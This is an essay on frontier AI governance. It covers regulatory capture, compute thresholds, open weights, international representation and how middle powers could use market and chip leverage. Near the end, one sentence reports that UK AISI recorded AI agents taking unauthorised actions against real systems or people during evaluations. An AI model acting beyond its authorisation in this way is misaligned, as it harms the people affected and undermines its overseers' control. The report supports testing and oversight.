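The investment firm a16z argued in an op-ed that the true purpose of AI safety rules is "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". According to Willison, supporters of the rival letter on open weights similarly warned that a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure. These critics have interests of their own, since a16z invests in start-ups and Nvidia, an early signatory of the open-weights letter, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

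Scott (2026), writing from the left, trusts neither camp. He accepts that many of the July signatories may be sincere, but asks what prevents the largest laboratories from imposing requirements that smaller rivals can't meet. Governments depend on the companies' expertise, so the companies that create the risks could help write the rules. He also points out that Google, Meta and OpenAI backed open weights while their employees signed the other letter. A company could gain from both by selling AI everywhere and keeping control of the most advanced systems.

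Political scientists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve private interests at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues found in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry had gained extensive influence over the American debate on regulating general-purpose AI. Such influence is a reason to look closely at who pays, though it doesn't by itself show that a particular rule is bad.

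The hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would hardly affect small firms directly. A training run of that size would take an H100 about 69 million hours at 40% of its top speed, which comes to around $140 million if the chip rents for $2 an hour. A university or new company with that budget can afford an audit. A low threshold would harm them much more, because a $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

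Open weights are a harder problem because a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published. If a rule required withdrawal after a bad test result, a frontier developer that had published its weights could not comply, however rich it was. Willison reported that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. But such a rule would effectively ban them at the frontier, which would benefit closed developers, including Anthropic.

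Governments could instead require tests before publication, exempt small developers, and have a neutral body assign the auditors. But the exemptions would let through a dangerous model that someone had trained cheaply, and its weights could not be recalled if the danger were discovered after publication. Neutral auditors would also need time to learn systems that the developers already understand. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act independently, so the White House could still influence the body that assigns them, even if companies could not.

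### Who gets a vote?

Most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models but don't produce them. They may still suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and job losses, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). Existing bodies have a poor record of including them. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the 11 non-member countries that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention was African. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September, the invited speakers were technology executives and Yoshua Bengio. IPS Journal complained that, apart from member states' representatives, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke.

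Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can respond faster and because no agreement works without the United States and China. Both points are sound, but they are better reasons for having a small group handle emergencies than for letting two governments write every rule. All members could vote on the rules and receive incident notices, while a small inspectorate handled secret information. Wider membership would slow changes to the limits, and some governments might trade their votes for chips or access to models.

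The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. This would also answer the objection about concentrated power. But the assembly would have no inspectors, and governments could ignore any pace it set for AI development.

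### What could other countries do without the United States?

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch and that the call is not binding. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by late October.

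Such a coalition could not control the pace of frontier AI development by limiting its own companies. A limit that every country except the United States and China obeyed would cover only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, according to figures from The Korea Times. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that the two countries released 73 leading models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. An adviser at a meeting in Ottawa said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen" (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

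Customers are a better source of leverage. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join the EU in making access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A developer that earned 30% of its €40 billion turnover in those markets would risk losing €12 billion a year, ten times the largest fine it could face under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

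Researchers disagree about how far this would change the models themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give stricter countries more paperwork. The opposing view is that many safety measures are part of the model, so making a separate version for each market costs too much and companies follow the strictest rules everywhere. Each view may be right about different rules. A duty to publish a risk report can affect what a company does in one country only, but a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will probably refuse them wherever it is sold. Neither kind of rule would apply to a model that a company used only for its own research.

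The coalition also has some power over chips. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed the September call, and South Korea, which LaForge and Orr would like to include, makes most high-bandwidth memory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that countries that control the supply could withhold advanced chips from an unregulated "compute haven". Using that power against the United States would be far riskier. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the coalition's companies rent much of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Washington could also respond by cutting off access to models, as it did in June.

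Testing and incident reports carry less risk of retaliation. According to Schwab and colleagues, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. A tester outside the United States can therefore find serious problems if it gets access to the models. Schwab and colleagues also discuss Leicht's argument that these countries should concentrate on how people use AI, because they can't bind American developers. But these countries can regulate data centres on their own territory, including American-owned ones. A Finnish or Singaporean law could let inspectors try out power meters and network taps there without waiting for the United States to join.
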